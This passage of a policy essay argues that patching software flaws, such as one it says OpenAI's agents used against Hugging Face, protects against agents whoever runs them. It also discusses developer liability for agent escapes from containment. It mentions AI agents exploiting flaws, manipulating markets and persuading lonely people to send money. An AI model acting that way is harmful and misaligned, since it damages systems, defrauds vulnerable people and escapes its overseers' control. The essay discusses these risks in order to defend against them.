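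The main reply to the critics is that protection works no matter who runs the agent. Fixing the software flaw that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face would also have stopped agents run by criminals, by foreign governments or by no one from using it, without the overseer needing to know which to expect. This is especially valuable when nobody can estimate how many outside agents there are.

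The reply is weaker for harms with no clear target to defend. A software patch won't stop an agent from manipulating a market or persuading a lonely person to send money, so an overseer still has to pursue the people behind some agents. The overseer can partly answer the objection about carelessness by making developers contribute to defences. Developers could, for example, give the maintainers of widely used software free access to their best models and pay for staff to check the results. They would then have a reason to support good defences, but the overseer should still hold them liable for escapes. Otherwise, they could treat the contribution as permission to test without proper containment.
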